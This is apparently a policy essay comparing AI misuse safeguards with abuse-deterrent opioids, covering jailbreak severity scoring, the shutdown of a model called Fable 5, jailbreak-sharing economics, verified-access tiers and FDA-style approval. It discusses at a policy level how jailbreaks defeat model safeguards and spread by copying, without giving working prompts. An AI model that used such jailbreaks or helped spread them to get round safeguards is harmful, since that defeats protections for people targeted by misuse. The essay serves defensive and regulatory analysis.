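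Anthropic's draft scale applies this principle strictly. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools gets the lowest rating, however easy it is to use. The company gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have scored highly. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

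Under this measure, every developer can excuse its own weaknesses by pointing to everyone else's. If ten models all give the same dangerous help, fixing only one achieves little, so none of them counts as having a serious problem, even though together they may have made an attack much easier.

Developers should compare the jailbroken model both with other AI models and with no AI at all. The first comparison shows whether one company's repair would help, and the second shows whether the industry as a whole has created a danger. Someone independent should also run the tests, since Anthropic made its comparison while trying to get its own product back on sale.

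### Limit public claims to the routes tested

FDA requires abuse-deterrence claims on opioid labels to specify the routes of abuse they cover. Some claims about AI safeguards are just as specific. Anthropic said that its new filter blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, which an outsider with access could check. In the same announcement, it said that Fable 5 "provides no such unique offensive capabilities" as its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, but no finite amount of testing can establish that.

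Careful wording did not stop many doctors from thinking that abuse-deterrent opioids were less addictive, and AI customers are unlikely to read system cards more closely. But regulators and researchers can hold a company to a precise claim, which matters more for AI because no agency approves the wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about safeguards, and found little evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses. A standard table of what testers tried and what they left out would be a good start.

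### Choose the follow-up studies before release

FDA chose its four OxyContin studies six years after the redesign, when it was too late to collect a better baseline. Choosing them earlier would not have guaranteed that Purdue finished them. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

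Before releasing a new safeguard, an AI developer could choose which outcomes to track, such as the share of randomly sampled conversations that involve misuse, how soon banned users return, and what blocked users do next. It should start measuring them before the safeguard goes live.

AI models may be replaced too quickly for this kind of study. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 after about three months, and a study of the old version might finish after most customers had stopped using it. But the developer can study the service across model versions instead, asking the same questions at every release. Frequent releases then become an advantage, because each one allows another before-and-after comparison.

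Keeping the records is the harder problem. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it store their data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. With Fable 5.1, it let eligible customers opt out until it could offer a system that keeps the data under their control. Those customers have good reasons to want privacy, but any misuse by them would be missing from the study.

### Decide in advance what would force a change

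The FDA took more than five years to ask Endo to withdraw the new Opana ER, while the US government acted against Fable 5 three days after its release. No one had published in advance what evidence would trigger either action.

The two sides disagree about why the government acted. Anthropic said the order gave no specific details of the security concern, and recalling models over a single narrow jailbreak would stop almost every new release in the industry. CNAS reports that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic is right that every model has narrow jailbreaks, but a company shouldn't be the only judge of whether a jailbreak in its own product is narrow.

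A list of triggers will miss surprises. Nobody would have listed a rare blood disorder as a trigger for Opana ER. The triggers should therefore be a minimum. On Anthropic's draft scale, for example, reviewers may raise a jailbreak's calculated severity if they think the formula has underestimated the danger, but they may not lower it.

The response to a jailbreak should also be graded. CNAS suggests responses ranging from repairing the jailbreak to checking users' identities to cutting off public access. Bills in Congress concentrate on the extreme end. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the government could block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A judge would have to order the suspension. WLRN's *With doomsday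 AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the rival FRONTIER Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict development for an "imminent catastrophic risk".

Those are reasonable conditions for a shutdown. They would be of little use in a case like Opana ER in 2013, when the evidence was worrying but limited.

### A hosted safeguard can change overnight

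Purdue could not alter a tablet that a pharmacy had already sold, but AI developers can change a system after release. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 the same evening it received the government's order, and the model later returned with a new filter. Developers can make smaller changes within hours.

AI safeguards can be repaired quickly, which is their biggest advantage over tablets but makes them harder to study. The new OxyContin stayed much the same for years, so researchers could pool four years of reports. A test of Fable 5's filters from 9 June describes a system that no longer existed on 1 July. Hasty repairs can also have side effects. Anthropic admitted that its new filter blocked harmless coding requests more often.

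### A jailbreak can be copied

People share recipes for defeating tablets too, but each user still has to buy a tablet and do the work by hand. A jailbreak may need only copying and pasting. Suppose that finding one takes D hours, n people share it, and each of them spends c hours putting it to use. The average cost per person is:

D/n + c

If the jailbreak takes 200 hours to find and half an hour to reuse (both figures are invented), the average time per user falls quickly as more people share it. The last two columns show the effect of the developer making the jailbreak twice as hard to find, or ten times as hard to reuse.

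| People sharing | Hours each (D = 200, c = 0.5) | Twice as hard to find (D = 400) | Ten times as hard to reuse (c = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200.5 | 400.5 | 205 |
| 10 | 20.5 | 40.5 | 25 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 5.2 |

Against a lone attacker, making a jailbreak harder to find works much better than making it harder to reuse. When 1,000 people share the jailbreak, doubling the search time adds 12 minutes per person, while making reuse harder adds four and a half hours. Account bans and identity checks can make reuse harder, because everyone who copies the jailbreak still needs an account. Reuse takes more of the total time than the search once n exceeds D/c, which is 400 people in the first version of the example.

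The developer can also limit how many people share each jailbreak by blocking it quickly. If it blocks each one after 20 users, and each replacement takes another 200 hours to find, the average time per user stays at 10.5 hours however many people want a jailbreak. That is 15 times the average when 1,000 people share a jailbreak that nobody blocks.

Quick repairs depend on someone reporting the problem. AI Frontiers found that most developers exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 accepts reports from anyone, but it doesn't pay for them.

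The average doesn't show that the first person spends all 200 hours and everyone else spends half an hour. A novice therefore only needs to know where others post jailbreaks, not how to discover one. A serious attacker may prefer to keep the method secret, since sharing it makes developers more likely to fix it. Developers therefore need to measure both D and c, but the red-team hours they usually publish are closer to D.

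### Downloaded weights cannot be recalled

When Endo stopped shipping Opana ER, the remaining tablets eventually ran out. People can keep using and copying an open-weight model after its developer stops distributing it, so deciding in advance what would force a withdrawal is pointless. Developers have to decide whether the risks are acceptable before release, and their tests should assume that someone will remove the trained refusals.

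Even an unreleased model can be dangerous. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a failed drug usually sits on a shelf and few people would want to steal it, whereas thieves could copy a model's weights and run them. A regulator that acts only at release may therefore be too late.

### The worst harms may be too rare to count

Researchers could compare OxyContin abuse before and after the redesign because thousands of people reported it. AI-assisted mass killings are too rare for this kind of comparison.

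Suppose a catastrophic attack would happen once every 20 years on average, and a new safeguard halves that rate. The expected number of attacks is 0.25 in the five years before the change and 0.125 in the five years after it, or 0.375 in total. The chance of seeing none in the whole decade is e^(−0.375), about 69%, so a before-and-after study would most likely find no attacks in either period, even though the safeguard prevents half of them on average.

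Researchers would have to use more frequent events as stand-ins, such as serious attempts that a filter blocked. The FDA does something similar when it approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, before knowing whether patients live longer. But a stand-in is useful only if it tracks the outcome that matters, and nobody managed to show that drug liking does. Developers don't need stand-ins for common harms such as fraud, because they can count cases directly.

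### Who gets hurt

A person who abuses opioids mostly harms themselves, while someone who misuses AI usually sets out to harm other people, so substitution should be judged differently in the two cases. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that deterrent tablets may be driving people to heroin and fentanyl. If so, the redesign has hurt some of the people it was supposed to protect. A developer owes no such protection to a fraudster who moves to a worse model, so only the effect on the fraudster's victims counts.

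A given amount of friction might prevent more misuse of AI than of opioids, at least among casual misusers, because many of them could drop the plan if it became too much trouble. A dependent person who can't crush a tablet still needs an opioid that day and will often turn to another source or drug. A spy agency with a budget and a deadline will also tend to look for another way rather than give up.

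The contrast has exceptions. Drug injection spread HIV to other people, and some people ask AI systems for help in harming themselves. When they do, a refusal that leaves them with a more dangerous option is much closer to the OxyContin problem.

### The burden on legitimate users

For the few patients who need an opioid that someone can crush, a doctor can still prescribe a conventional product.

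Researchers who use AI have fared worse. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it sent almost all biology questions to a weaker model. Two months later it cut the number sent by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). That mainly helped people with health or educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research. Anthropic argued that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months, which would have kept it from everyone else too.

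A patient can see that a tablet won't crush, but when Fable 5 launched, some of the safeguards affecting researchers who develop advanced language models were hidden. After complaints, Anthropic made them visible and told Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard may make it harder to attack, but a researcher who doesn't know that it has affected an answer could draw false conclusions from it, which does more damage than the annoyance of a visible refusal.

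Anthropic said that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives, partly because the company now allowed the model to look for software flaws.

### Restricted access for verified users

The obvious remedy is to check who users are and give trusted ones more access. OpenAI began doing this for cybersecurity in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. It later added higher tiers for people who could show they defend computer systems, and gave the top tiers GPT-5.4-Cyber. That model refuses fewer legitimate security requests, and OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Anthropic is working with the US government to set up a programme for life scientists and has enrolled the first participants.

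Opioids already had a system of this kind, because nobody could legally get OxyContin without a prescription. Many tablets still reached people who misused them, through patients who sold their supply and through pill mills. Checking a person's identity or job doesn't reveal what they will do with the product, or who else will use it. People misusing AI have already used shared accounts and stolen credentials.

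AI developers have an advantage over doctors, who rarely find out what happens to a tablet after the patient leaves. A developer can watch how a verified account behaves and close it the same day. The developer can also give a cybersecurity firm help with software flaws but not with biological viruses, so a leak exposes only part of what the model can do.

The main drawback of restricted access is that it shuts out people without the right credentials, such as independent researchers, students, and scientists in countries that a company doesn't serve. It also lets companies decide who counts as a real scientist. Restricted access still seems the best response for work that is both valuable and dangerous, because the alternatives are to refuse everyone or trust everyone. Programmes should publish their criteria and rejection rates, and allow appeals.

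Better identity checks might also have narrowed the Fable 5 shutdown. The government's order covered only foreign nationals, but the company disabled the model for Americans too because it couldn't tell the two groups of users apart.

### Should AI have its own FDA?

Carpenter and Ezell define FDA-style regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. The regulator requires certain tests before a product's release and uses the results to decide whether to allow it. Each power strengthens the other, because companies test more carefully when approval of their next product depends on it.

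The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) makes a similar case, arguing that we know much of what we do about drugs because an agency required companies to produce evidence, whereas large technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense. *Certified Safe* (2024) also favours seriously considering an approval process for advanced AI, but only after governments have taken several preparatory steps.

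Carpenter and Ezell are more doubtful. A drug is a fixed molecule, but other companies can modify an AI model or connect it to new tools. It's unclear when the result counts as a new product. Drug regulators can also use large trials and look for well-known dangers such as liver damage, while AI regulators have neither trials nor well-known dangers to guide them on catastrophic risks. A developer might also hide a new model, although training the largest ones takes so much computing power that data-centre operators could notice.

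Requiring approval before release might still work for AI. When US drug regulation began in 1906, regulators had no general power to block a drug from sale. They began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness only from 1962. AI regulation could develop gradually in the same way, but society might not recover from the first severe failure.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a general-purpose model could slow progress across the whole economy, and that requiring approval favours large companies with lawyers and compliance teams over start-ups and universities. Both problems are real, but the harm from delay depends on how long approval takes, and nobody has proposed putting an AI model through the years of trials that a new drug needs.

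The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval, but after the Fable 5 shutdown it wrote that the government's informal approach was in some ways worse, because it had no public standard, published reasoning or route of appeal. This criticism is fair, because officials can still stop a model without a formal approval system, and companies then have to guess what will make them do it.

In November 2026, two members of Congress introduced a bill to make reviews of powerful AI models compulsory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers would give the National Security Agency access to these models before release. The agency would have 30 days to evaluate each one, with a possible 30-day extension, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the agency missed the deadline, the developer could release the model. This limits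 delays, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

The opioid record gives some support to each side. FDA's power over approvals and labels got companies to run trials they might otherwise have skipped. But FDA also approved Opana ER, and the worst problems appeared only after people began to inject it. A 30-day review of an AI model could catch weak safeguards but could not show how misusers would adapt over the following year, so the reviewer would also need data and powers after release.

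The bill would also require another review after a "substantial modification". If that term covered changes to filters, a developer might have to wait a month to block a jailbreak that people were already sharing. Developers should be free to tighten a safeguard immediately and have the agency check it afterwards.
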